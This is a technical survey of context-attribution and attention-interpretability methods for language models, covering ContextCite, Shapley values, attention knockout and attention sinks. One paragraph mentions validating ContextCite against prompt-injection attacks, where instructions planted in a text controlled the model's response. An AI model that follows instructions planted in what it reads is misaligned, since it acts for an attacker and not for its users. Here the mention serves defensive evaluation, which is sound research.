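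The same rule is likely to pick the wrong groups in text. Embedding-layer vectors represent words before attention adds context, so the method matches similar words rather than similar statements. In the spare-key prompt, suppressing "key" in "The spare key is in the drawer" would also suppress "key" in the question. A second sentence that gave the location as "next to the cutlery" might share no similar word with the first, so it would not be suppressed.

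### Removing random subsets

Another solution is to remove many random groups and work out each span's contribution from the results. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, do this with sentences. In each run, their method (ContextCite) keeps or removes every sentence with equal probability. It deletes the text instead of masking it. The original response stays fixed, and ContextCite records the probability $p$ that the model gives to it. It then fits a linear model:

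$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not, and the weight $w_i$ becomes the sentence's score. The left-hand side replaces $p$ because a probability must be between 0 and 1, while the sum on the right can take any value.

In the paper's main example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite makes 32 runs. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights and a constant from 32 results, because infinitely many solutions fit. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and sets most of them to zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, and here two did. The results formed four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of the effects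 of removing each. In theory, the number of runs needed grows with the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

To check the linear model, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove new random subsets and compare the order of the predicted effects with the order of the measured probabilities. The rank correlation between them, called the linear datamodeling score (LDS), is 1 when the orders match. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports that ContextCite on Llama-3-8B scored 0.97 for questions about a Wikipedia article, 0.94 for news summaries and 0.87 for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. HotpotQA also had the lowest score on the other two models tested. Part of the reason may be that some facts matter only in combination, which a sum of separate effects can't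 represent.

Some of the best evidence for ContextCite comes from cases where the cause is known. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in a text to control the response, then checked whether ContextCite gave the planted sentence the highest score. It did in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B and in 18 of 20 handwritten attacks on the smaller Phi-3-mini. But a planted instruction is easy to identify because it is usually the only sentence of its kind.

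The two-span example shows how the random-subset method works in harder cases. To keep the arithmetic short, we fit the log-probability gain directly and ignore the LASSO penalty. The four combinations (neither span, A only, B only, both) are equally common. A's weight is then the average gain with A present minus the average gain with A absent.

- If both spans state the same fact, the average is 3 with A and 1.5 without it, so the weight is 1.5.
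- If the answer needs both spans, the average is 1.5 with A and 0 without it, so the weight is again 1.5.

The misleading zero is gone, but the two prompts now look the same. The weight of 1.5 is also an average over prompts with about half of their sentences missing, so it is not the drop from hiding A in the full prompt.

The fit's errors are a warning sign, because it is off by 0.75 nats on each of the four combinations. With both spans present, it predicts a gain of 3.75 nats for the repeated fact and 2.25 for the dependent pair, when the true gain is 3. The LDS barely reflects these errors. It is 0.82 over the four combinations in both cases, since the predicted order is nearly right. A user who suspects repeated facts should therefore check the size of the errors on new subsets as well as the correlation.

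The problem gets worse with more copies. If five sentences state the same fact, the answer changes only when all five are missing, which happens in one of every 32 random subsets on average. With 32 runs, there is a 36% chance that it never happens, and the runs then provide no evidence to ContextCite that any of the five matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues name repeated information as a likely cause of failure, and suggest testing the fit on a few runs left out of it.

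They also give a sentence-level version of the "Marie Curie" problem. If the response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the model can predict the age from the first sentence without access to the source of the birth year.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a prompt, the method starts with every span hidden and reveals them one at a time. Each span receives the gain it brings when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. If $v(T)$ is the log-probability of the answer when only the spans in $T$ are visible, the value of A in a prompt with two spans is

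$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(AB) - v(B)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain from showing A alone, and the second is the drop from hiding A alone. The next table adds a third case, in which the spans contribute 1.5 nats each and do not interact.

| Measurement | Same fact twice | Both spans needed | Separate contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop from hiding only A | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
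| Gain from showing only A | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Drop from hiding both | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight of A from random subsets | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value of A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The Shapley value is 1.5 in all three columns. This is reasonable for dividing credit, for example to pay the publishers of the documents behind an answer. It is less useful for studying how a model used its prompt, because the averaging hides the difference between a spare copy and an essential step. The first two rows together distinguish the three cases, and the second row requires only one extra run per span.

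With more than two copies of a fact, Shapley values have an advantage over random subsets because they always add up to the total. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) lists this property, called efficiency, among the rules that define them. If five copies are together worth 3 nats, each gets a Shapley value of 0.6. A linear fit to every possible subset would give each copy 0.19, since a copy matters only when the other four are missing, which is true in one case out of 16.

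The main obstacle is the number of runs required. Exact values need a run for every subset of spans, which is 1,024 runs for 10 spans and more than a million for 20. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) finds exact computation feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also warns that an approximation step assumes documents are independent, although documents retrieved for the same question often overlap.

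*TracLLM* (2025), which traces answers back through long texts, describes the usual shortcut for estimating Shapley values, which is to add the texts in random orders and average each text's effect over a sample of those orders. Kernel SHAP estimates the same values by fitting a weighted regression to runs on random subsets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that, with the same number of runs, ContextCite picked sentences whose removal had a larger effect than those Kernel SHAP picked, especially when runs were few.

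*MaxShapley* (2025) computes exact Shapley values with little compute by changing what they measure. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a group of sources is the sum of the highest scores in the group for each point. Two sources that make the same point share the credit. But if a point is supported only by two sources together, taking the highest score misses their joint contribution. The method also never hides a source from the model that wrote the answer, so it measures how well the source supports the answer rather than how much the model relied on it.

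### Comparisons on newer models

In 2026, Trinh and colleagues compared four methods, not including AtMan, on Llama-3-8B and two models from the newer Qwen3 family. AttriBoT is a faster approximation of leave-one-out, and TracLLM combines leave-one-out scores with a guided search. TokenShapley computes Shapley-style values from the model's hidden states. The table gives the range of LDS over the three datasets.

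| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.87–0.97 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.77–0.90 |
| AttriBoT | 0.76–0.88 | 0.85–0.94 | 0.75–0.88 |
| TracLLM | 0.64–0.82 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.67–0.73 |
| TokenShapley | 0.12–0.39 | 0.12–0.56 | 0.11–0.46 |

ContextCite has the highest scores, but it is the only one of the four methods built to predict the effects of random removals. Removing each method's top-ranked segment gives a less consistent result. On the Wikipedia questions with Llama-3-8B, the log-probability fell by 64 for ContextCite and 39 for AttriBoT. With Qwen3-8B, it fell by 62 for ContextCite and 100 for AttriBoT. Exact leave-one-out always picks the segment whose removal causes the largest drop, so the Llama result probably reflects AttriBoT's approximations of it. Trinh and colleagues caution that both tests favour methods based on removal.

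A method can be good at finding the passages an annotator would mark but bad at finding the ones whose removal changes the output. In *TokenShapley* (2025), the method's five top-ranked candidates matched the labelled evidence slightly better than ContextCite's did, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.417 against 0.412 on 1,000 questions. However, TokenShapley predicts the effects of removal poorly.

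Trinh and colleagues also tested for overlap in realistic prompts. They gave the models 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six relevant segments of text, and measured how much the text improved accuracy. Showing Qwen3-32B only the segment that TracLLM ranked highest recovered 86% of this improvement, while removing that segment from the full text lost only 25% of it. As with the repeated fact in the toy example, one segment is nearly sufficient but the other five can mostly replace it, so a test that only hides segments would understate what that segment can contribute.

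The model's weights can also hold a second copy of a fact, and no change to the prompt can hide that copy. To study this, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the documents that supplied three of the six segments. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM then shifted downwards, and the rankings changed considerably. When the researchers adapted the methods to label each segment by whether fine-tuning had covered its source, none was right more than 52% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%.

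A segment that supports the answer can get a score near zero if the model would have given the same answer without it. Some researchers call this unfaithful attribution, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard it as correct, if unintuitive, because the answer did not depend on the segment. Their view fits the question of which part of the prompt the model relied on. But a low score doesn't show whether the segment was irrelevant or repeated something the model already knew. Hiding all the segments helps to separate these cases, since an answer that stays just as probable did not need any of them.

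Other recent work reduces the computation leave-one-out requires without changing what it measures. Liaw and colleagues start from one backward pass, which gives the effect of slightly weakening each token. They use computations in random directions to estimate how that effect changes as the weakening grows, and they test the few most influential tokens directly. If the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough, the number of computations depends on the required accuracy, not the prompt's length. Their experiment used only twelve short passages and a one-billion-parameter model, and they concede that testing each passage directly may be faster at that size. Even a perfect estimate would still be a leave-one-out score, so two copies of the same fact would each get zero.

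## Experiments that stop only the final position from reading a span

A final-position knockout sets the span's entries in the final position's row of the attention mask to minus infinity and leaves every other row unchanged. Relay tokens can therefore still carry the span's content to the final position, which span occlusion would prevent.

Blocking attention to the span from only the final position also takes less compute. No earlier position depends on the final one, so each test can reuse the cached keys and values for the rest of the prompt and run only the final token through the model.

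### Direct and total effects

The smallest useful case has three positions:

```
span ----------------------------> final position ---> next token
    \                              ^
     \------> relay token --------/
```

The span's content can arrive by the upper route, in one step, or by the lower one, in two.

Let $f(d, r)$ be the log-probability of the answer. Here $d$ is 1 if the final position can read the span and 0 if a mask prevents it, and $r$ is the same for the relay token. A final-position knockout measures the direct effect, and span occlusion measures the total effect:

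$$\text{direct} = f(1,1) - f(0,1) \qquad \text{total} = f(1,1) - f(0,0)$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{total} = \text{direct} + \big[f(0,1) - f(0,0)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the value of the relay route when the direct route is closed. Cutting only the relay token's reading instead measures the relay route's value when the direct route is open, $f(1,1) - f(1,0)$. The effects of the two single cuts therefore need not add up to the total effect, for the same reason that the scores of two overlapping spans need not. Four invented cases, in nats, show how large the gap can be.

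| Log-probability drop | Either route is enough | Both routes are needed | Separate contributions | Routes oppose each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final position cut (direct effect) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the relay token cut | 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Both cut (total effect) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

In the last column, the relay token carries content that favours a rival answer, so the direct effect is larger than the total effect. A direct effect is therefore not a lower bound on the total effect.

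The two effects are equal when no token comes between the span and the final position. This is rare for a user's text in a chat model, because the software adds several formatting tokens before the model's reply, and any of them can pass information from the span to the final position.

### Factual recall, a few layers at a time

Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout to find out when a model uses each part of a factual prompt. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". The subject is "Beats Music", and the other words express the relation. They tested GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

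They did not cut all the layers at once. For a span $S$ and a window $W$ of neighbouring layers, they set

$$M^{\ell}_{nj} = -\infty \quad \text{for } j \in S,\ \ell \in W$$

in every head, and then moved the window up through the model. The window covered nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Cutting the whole stack would show whether the final position's reading mattered, and the moving window also gives some idea of when.

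Blocking the final position from reading the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from reading the relation lowered the probability by 35–45% at most, with the largest drops in earlier layers. This order held whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence, so the final position seems to take in the relation before the subject.

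*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same order in a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, using a different method. The paper converted the final position's intermediate vectors into vocabulary tokens, as if each layer were the last. A word for the relation ranked first at around layer 16 in 43% of English prompts, and the switch to the correct answer was most common at layer 21.

Geva and colleagues also found that in 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention block added to the final position an update whose top vocabulary token was the eventual answer. The share fell to 30.2% when the final position was blocked from attending to the subject. So the final position often collects "Apple" itself from the subject tokens, where earlier layers have already added facts about the company.

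Part of the 60% drop came from blocking the prompt's first token, which did substantial damage regardless of which word it was, as one would expect of an attention sink. When the researchers left that token visible, the largest drop in probability from blocking the subject was 40%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation anywhere in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The two peaks remained but were lower.

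In another of their tests, the last subject token acted as a relay for the rest of the subject. They blocked the final position from attending to all the subject's tokens except one. GPT-2's prediction usually survived if the last subject token was the one left visible; otherwise, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50–100%. The last token had already attended to the others. Blocking only the earlier tokens of a long name would therefore have almost no effect, although the model could hardly identify the subject without them.

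Geva and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention in some layers does not undo the transfer of information in earlier ones. To reduce this problem, they blocked attention across windows of adjacent layers, testing widths from 1 to 21. Wider windows caused larger drops in the predicted answer's probability. In GPT-2, blocking the final position from reading the relation tokens in only one layer made no significant difference, probably because the reading is spread over several layers.

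They add that a link is critical if removing it does damage, even if some information leaked past the cut. This is a fair defence of their positive results, but it does not apply to a window with no effect. Widening the window helps only with leakage along the same link, so a relay token can still carry the content.

### Windows over instructions and demonstrations

*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* applied five-layer windows to a prompt with more parts. Each prompt contains system instructions, a few solved grid puzzles (the demonstrations) and a test grid, for which the model must write the output grid. The study blocked attention to one part at a time and recorded how much the correct answer's mean log-probability per token changed.

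In Qwen3-1.7B, blocking the demonstrations in early layers made the correct answer more probable, and blocking them after roughly layer 13 made it less probable. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks, blocking the system message caused a collapse around layers 5–9 and a change in the opposite direction in layers 10–18. The system message normally opens a prompt, so blocking it may also have hidden the first token. Given the GPT-2 and GPT-J results, that possibility is a reason to doubt that the instructions themselves caused the collapse.

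The third model has a separate encoder for the prompt, so the study blocked every decoder position from reading the demonstrations. The answer became less probable when the blocked window of layers fell between about layers 3 and 17. This blocks more positions than a final-position knockout does, so the three profiles don't measure quite the same thing.

The study divides each change by the size of the model's own unmodified score, and warns against comparing the resulting percentages between models. For example, if the answer's mean log-probability per token is −0.01 in one model and −1 in another, a cut that lowers both values by 0.01 nats is a change of −100% for the first model and −1% for the second. Only the sign of a change and the layers where it occurs can be compared between models. The study also calls these results exploratory, since they come from one selected prompt.

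### A question before or after an image

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* blocked the final position from reading a span in all layers at once. It examines why most of the image-input models tested did worse when the question came before the image, even though having the question first would be expected to help. On NaturalBench, a set of adversarial visual questions, Qwen3-VL-8B got 27.0% of question groups entirely right with the question first and 35.1% with the image first. Of the five models tested, all but Gemma-3-27B had a gap of this kind.

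The paper's explanation is that the final position hardly reads a question that comes before hundreds of image tokens. The first evidence is that the final position's attention to the question peaked, across the layers, at 0.068 when the question came before the image and at 0.148 when it came after. Its attention to the image peaked at 0.237 with the question first and at 0.094 with the question last. These averages come from 150 yes/no questions that the researchers picked because the model answered them correctly only when the question came last. The researchers present the averages as illustrations of the mechanism, not as typical values.

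The researchers ran the knockout on a separate sample of 250 pairs, each with an image and a yes/no question, chosen without regard to the model's answers. They stopped the final position from attending to the question, the image, or a random stretch of text of the same size. The table shows the change in accuracy.

| Span hidden from the final position | Question before the image | Question after the image |
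|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| Image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text | +0.004 | −0.008 |

The 95% confidence interval is 0.020 to 0.096 for the fall of 0.056, and 0.040 to 0.152 for the fall of 0.096. The other four changes are indistinguishable from zero. The paper also reports direct tests showing that the effect of a cut depends on the order, both for the question ($p \approx 0.006$) and for the image ($p \approx 0.001$). These tests are better evidence of that dependence than finding one result significant and another not.

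Unmodified accuracy was only 0.576 with the question first and 0.588 with the question last. Guessing would give about 0.5 if the two answers are equally common, so the model had little accuracy to lose. The fall of 0.056 amounts to 14 of the 250 pairs, and the rise of 0.004 to one. The two orders differ by only three pairs, so this sample barely shows the gap that the experiment was meant to explain. On all of NaturalBench, the same model got 75.3% of single pairs right with the question first and 79.2% with the question last. A continuous score, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, would have been more informative.

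When the question came last, blocking the final position from reading the image did not reduce performance, as the zero in the table shows. The model still needed information from the image to answer the question. The question's tokens come after the image and can read it, so they probably passed that information on to the final position.

The same reasoning applies to the +0.004. When the question comes first, the image tokens can read it and may relay it. The researchers showed the model one picture with two different questions. With the question first, the image tokens' vectors differed between the two runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.825 in the last layer. With the image first, they were identical, as the causal mask guarantees. Most of the change was common to both questions, and only about 5% was specific to which one the model saw. This is weak evidence that the image tokens carry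 the question's content, but it leaves the possibility open, so some of the loss from hiding the image could come from losing information about the question.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* notes in an appendix that the cut measures what the final position reads directly from the question, beyond what reaches it through relay tokens, and not its total access to the question. The main text nevertheless concludes that the question's position controls what the answer "is computed from". The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the final position's direct reading of the question matters when the question comes last and has no detectable effect when it comes first.

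The paper reports a wider cut that also reaches the relay tokens. When this cut hid the image in the question-first order, accuracy fell by 0.204, from 0.576 to 0.372. A model that has only lost information should drift towards chance accuracy, not well below it, so I would attribute part of the fall to disturbance from the mask. The paper describes this version as less clean and uses it only as supporting evidence.

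The better support for their explanation comes from changing the prompt. Repeating the question after the image raised group accuracy from 27.0% to 35.0%, about the same as putting the question last. Adding extra copies of the image or blank padding had little effect, and accuracy reached only 29.2% with a short cue in place of the full repeated question. These tests use no masks, so they avoid the out-of-distribution problem. They show that a full question near the end helps, but they don't show that direct reading is the reason, because the tokens after the repeated question could also relay information from it.

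### When either route is enough

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured both routes on the same prompts. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of four panels, each showing a different shape with a letter inside, and asked, for example, "What is the letter inside the star?" The span is one token, the name of the shape, and the final position is the colon of "Answer:". The seven tokens between them are the question mark, the formatting that separates the user's turn from the model's, and the word "Answer".

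The experiment used 500 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, so unmodified accuracy is 100%. Each cut covers all heads and layers.

| Tokens that cannot read the shape's name | Correct answer kept |
|---|---|
| Only the final token | 99.7% |
| Only the seven tokens between | 90.6% |
| All eight later tokens | 25.3% |

As a control, the researchers stopped all eight tokens from reading the word just before the shape's name, and 99.9% of the model's answers stayed the same.

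When the name is hidden from every position after it, the model does about as well as random guessing among the four letters, a total effect of 74.7 percentage points lost. Stopping only the final position from reading the name loses 0.3 points, which is the direct effect, and cutting only the relays loses 9.4, so the two single cuts together account for 9.7. This is close to the invented case where either route is enough, and an experimenter who ran only the final-position knockout would have missed nearly all of the effect.

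The image gave the same pattern. Stopping the final token from reading it left 98.5% of answers correct, and stopping the seven tokens between the image and the final token left 96.4% correct. Blocking those seven tokens and also 32 selected heads at the final token left 2.6% correct. Oddly, blocking only those 32 heads did more damage (88.2% correct) than blocking all 1,152 heads at the final token (98.5%), perhaps because the remaining heads kept supplying information that no longer fit.

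Gandikota and colleagues also blocked 16 heads at the final token from attending to any of the text. Only 7.8% of answers survived, compared with 99.8% when they blocked 16 random heads from the same layers. Blocking the selected 16 heads did much more damage than hiding only the shape's name from every head, because it also cut them off from the relay tokens.

The same model shows a large direct effect when no position in between can relay the information. In another task, several panels matched, and the model listed their letters, separated by commas. The final position was now a comma, immediately after the last letter listed. Choosing the next letter depended on which panel that last letter came from. When the researchers stopped the comma from reading it, the model repeated the letter in 67.8% of cases. With ordinary photographs, when they stopped the comma from reading the object just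 named, the model named it again in 79.6% of cases.

The list task also shows a weakness of layer windows. Cutting the comma's reading of the last letter in layers 0–24 left 96.9% of answers unchanged, and so did cutting it in layers 20–35. The comma can therefore get the information it needs in either early or late layers. Cutting the link in every layer makes the model repeat itself, but a sweep of five-layer windows would probably have found almost no effect, because every such window lies entirely inside one of these two ranges.

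### Reading a null result

When a final-position knockout doesn't change the output, the final position did not need to read the span directly in the cut layers to produce that output, given that all other routes were open. This doesn't show that the model ignored the span, which in the shapes task was the one word that determined the answer.

The small effect of cutting the direct link doesn't show that the link carried no usable information. Gandikota and colleagues used activation patching to replace what the 16 heads read at the shape's name with values from another prompt, and in 47.3% of cases the answer changed to the panel that the other prompt asked about. The link does carry usable information, but cutting it has almost no effect because the relays carry that information too.

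The yes/no score may also miss part of the direct effect. This could help explain why results on the shapes task differ so much from those on the template prompts of Xu and colleagues, where direct reading typically accounted for most of an input's effect, although the prompts and models differ too.

Running span occlusion on the same prompt removes much of the ambiguity.

| Final-position knockout | Span occlusion | Most likely explanation |
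|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | The output did not need this span, though the model may have had the same information from elsewhere |
| No change | Large drop | Relay tokens carry enough of the content on their own |
| Large drop | Similar drop | The final position's own reading is necessary; the relays may be necessary too |
| Large drop | Little change | The routes oppose each other, or the smaller cut disturbed the model |

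For the third row, a further run that stops only the tokens between the span and the final position from reading the span can separate the two possibilities. If this run causes little or no drop, the direct route is enough by itself. If it causes a drop as large as those in the other runs, the model needs both routes.

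## What attention mass from the final position measures

Attention mass comes from an ordinary run of the model, so it needs no mask and raises no out-of-distribution problem. Its weakness is that the term covers several different measures, because the definition doesn't specify which heads and layers to average, whether to sum or average the weights within a span, or how to treat special tokens such as the start-of-text marker.

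### One run, several rankings

An invented prompt has a start marker (1 token), an instruction (10 tokens), a document (60 tokens) and a question (10 tokens). On average over all heads and layers, the final position gives 0.50 of its attention to the start marker, 0.10 to the instruction, 0.24 to the document and 0.16 to the question. In the last layer alone, these shares are 0.60, 0.18, 0.10 and 0.12.

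| Method | Instruction | Document | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, sum, marker counted with the instruction | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| All layers, sum, marker dropped and the rest rescaled to 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| The same, but as a mean per token | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Last layer, sum, marker dropped and the rest rescaled to 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Any of the three spans can come first, depending on the method, although all the numbers describe the same run.

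Rescaling after averaging over heads preserves the ranking of the remaining spans, but rescaling before averaging can reverse it. Suppose one head gives 0.90 to the marker, 0.08 to span A and 0.02 to span B, while another gives them 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The plain averages are 0.19 for A and 0.31 for B. Rescaling each head first gives 0.57 for A and 0.43 for B, because a head that puts little attention on either span now counts as much as one that puts most of its attention on them.

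Two papers from 2026 chose almost opposite methods. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, tested whether writing the answer in capitals, or in aLtErNaTiNg case, draws a model's attention to it. According to their appendix, they take the last layer, average its heads, drop the system prompt and special tokens, rescale the rest to 1 and add up the weights on the answer. (Their main text instead defines the measure over all layers and heads.)

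They also seem to average the attention from every position in the prompt, not just the final one. This lowers the average for late spans, because positions before a span cannot attend to it. Before rescaling, a span that starts 90% of the way through the prompt can average at most about 0.10, even if the final position attends only to that span.

In *G-IdiomAlign*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for the equivalent of an idiom in another language, with or without a short English explanation (a gloss). They averaged attention over all layers, heads and positions that produce the answer, and included every token of the prompt. For correct answers with a gloss, the median attention mass was 0.07 on the gloss, 0.03 on the idiom and 0.90 on everything else. A single token received 57% of that remainder, or about half of all the attention. The paper doesn't identify the token, but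 it was probably an attention sink. Excluding it and rescaling would roughly double the gloss's mass, to 0.14.

The idiom's median mass was 0.06 without the gloss and 0.03 with it. Since the attention weights add up to 1, any weight on the gloss leaves less for other tokens, so this drop doesn't show that the model relied less on the idiom. The gloss received slightly more mass in correct answers (0.07) than in wrong ones (0.06). Ye and colleagues present this difference only as a correlation.

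Averages can also hide where attention is concentrated. In Qwen2.5-7B, Dillitzer and colleagues found the largest effect of alternating case in layer 24 of 28, which a last-layer measure leaves out. Attention mass on the answer rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points across that layer's heads, but by 18.9 points in one of them. Some researchers therefore learn a weight for each head instead of counting all heads equally.

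### From mass to removal in one head

The earlier formula for masking shows what attention mass leaves out. If the other attention scores stay fixed, masking a span changes a head's output by

$$m(\bar v_R - \bar v_S)$$

Here $m$ is the head's attention mass on the span (written $A$ earlier), and $\bar v_S$ and $\bar v_R$ are the weighted averages of the values inside the span and in the rest of the text.

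The effect of removing a span is its attention mass multiplied by a difference in content, so attention mass alone doesn't determine the effect. An example with two invented heads, whose values have two numbers each, shows how much mass and effect can differ.

| | Similar values | Opposed values |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass $m$ | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average value in the span, $\bar v_S$ | (3, 4) | (−3, −4) |
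| Average value elsewhere, $\bar v_R$ | (3.1, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Output in the ordinary run | (3.04, 4) | (2.7, 3.6) |
| Output with the span masked | (3.1, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Length of the change | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The head on the left puts twelve times as much attention mass on its span as the head on the right does, but masking the span changes the left head's output by only about an eighth as much.

Dillitzer and colleagues' results show that in real models, too, attention mass on an option can rise while the option becomes less useful. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct option an average mass of 0.017. Putting that option in capitals raised its mass to 0.022, and accuracy rose from 29.6% to 44.4%. Putting it in alternating case, with the rest of the text in lowercase, raised its mass further, to 0.027, but accuracy fell to 21.1%. The gain from capitals is unsurprising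 because only the correct option was in capitals. Alternating case breaks a word into unusual tokens, so the model probably attended to the option more but got less information from it.

An experimenter can calculate the one-head effect without a masked run. If $o$ is the head's ordinary output, the change also equals

$$\frac{m}{1-m}\,(o - \bar v_S)$$

and the ordinary run supplies all three quantities. The length of the change is still not its effect on the answer. The head's output matrix may shrink it, or it may raise the logits of the answer and its main rival equally.

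Beyond the first layer, the other scores can change, and what changes depends on the mask. A final-position knockout leaves the keys and values at all earlier positions unchanged, but the final position's own vector changes after the first cut. This changes its queries in later layers, and therefore its attention weights on the rest of the prompt.

Span occlusion also changes the keys and values of tokens after the span from the second layer onwards, because those tokens can no longer attend to it. The values inside the span stay the same. Relay tokens therefore lose content, which changes $\bar v_R$, but the formula treats $\bar v_R$ as fixed. Summing the formula over all heads also ignores how later layers respond to each change, including any compensation.

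### Attention sinks

The mass on a span depends heavily on how much a sink takes first. Researchers have reported very large shares:

- In GPT2-Medium, the first token gets 52% of all attention, and is the most-read token for 76% of the combinations of reading position and head, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024).
- In Llama 3.1 405B, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, put the share at almost 80% for a typical prompt. They also give 80% as the share of heads with strong sinks, which is a different quantity. By their usual standard, a head counts if it gives the first token an average weight of at least 0.3.
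- In a 15-billion-parameter model studied by Qiu and colleagues, the average was 46.7%, and 83% in one layer. These figures come from a summary by Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*.

Such figures usually average over many reading positions, so the final position's share may be higher or lower.

A sink need not be the first token. In the translation model NLLB-200, the decoder reads the source sentence through separate attention heads. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) estimates that these heads place about 83% of their attention on the end-of-sentence marker and 12% on the words. Dropping only the first token would leave this sink in place. Dropping all special tokens would remove it, but could miss an ordinary word at the start of a prompt, which *When Attention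 Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes can also be a sink.

The most common explanation for attention sinks is that the softmax forces each head's attention weights to add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. The first token can take the surplus because every later position can attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that this token's value vectors are unusually short, so a large weight on it adds little to the output. Its keys are short too, but they point in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, which keeps the attention scores high.

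Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise the head attends to the start marker, whose value vector is the shortest in the example, so the head contributes almost nothing.

They argue that such idle heads are useful because repeated attention makes the vectors at different positions more alike. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt, for example from "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the start marker, and the attention patterns became smoother.

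*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) proposes a different cause. At one layer, the first token's vector becomes very large and almost identical across inputs. Sinks appear in later layers, so the paper attributes them to this change rather than to the softmax. This change cannot explain the apostrophe head, which attends to the start marker before any layer has enlarged its vector.

Gating experiments by Qiu and colleagues also suggest that large activations don't fully explain attention sinks. The experiments multiplied each head's output by a learned gate, so a head could contribute nothing without needing a sink. With a separate gate for each head, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation fell from about 1,053 to 94. According to Rizwan and colleagues, a version with one gate score for all heads also reduced the activations, but the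 first token still received 30.1% of attention. Large activations may therefore help to build a sink, but shrinking them in this second version did not remove most of it.

*BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that attention sinks carry global information that shapes the output. In a causal model, a sink at the first token cannot carry information about the rest of the prompt, because that token never attends to any other. A fixed start marker therefore has the same vectors in every prompt. Later sinks, such as those on image patches, can carry such information.

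Masking a start marker therefore removes no information about the prompt, but it can still severely disrupt the model's computation. If a head gives the marker 0.95 of its attention and the marker's value vector is zero, the head's output is normally $0.05\,\bar v_R$. Masking the marker changes the output to $\bar v_R$, which is twenty times as large.

This fits the finding that made sinks well known. Rizwan and colleagues recount that in 2023 Xiao and colleagues ran models on long streams of text and kept only recent tokens in the cache. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping four initial tokens brought it back down. This also fits the damage Geva and colleagues saw when they blocked the first token of factual prompts.

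When a span opens the prompt, its measured masking effect and attention mass are both too high for reasons unrelated to its wording. The simplest remedy is to leave the first token out of the span, keep it visible in masked runs, and report its attention mass separately.

In models designed without attention sinks, gating increases the raw attention mass on ordinary text. However, a gated head can give a span 0.90 of its attention and then close the gate, so that nothing reaches the residual stream. Anyone who measures attention mass in such a model should also record the gate's value.

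Rizwan and colleagues report that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, replace softmax attention with a running summary of the text, and that the other 24 use gated attention. Attention mass in the usual sense exists only in those 24 layers, and an attention mask cannot hide a span from the other 69. The developers have published benchmark scores for the model but no measurements of its attention sinks.

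It is also uncertain how reliably gates remove sinks. Rizwan and colleagues trained four models of about one million parameters and found that the gate did not have its published effect. Changing the training objective removed almost all of the sink without any change to the architecture. Results from such small models are weak evidence about current ones, but they are a reason to measure the first token's share of attention even in a gated model.

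### Length, position and mixed content

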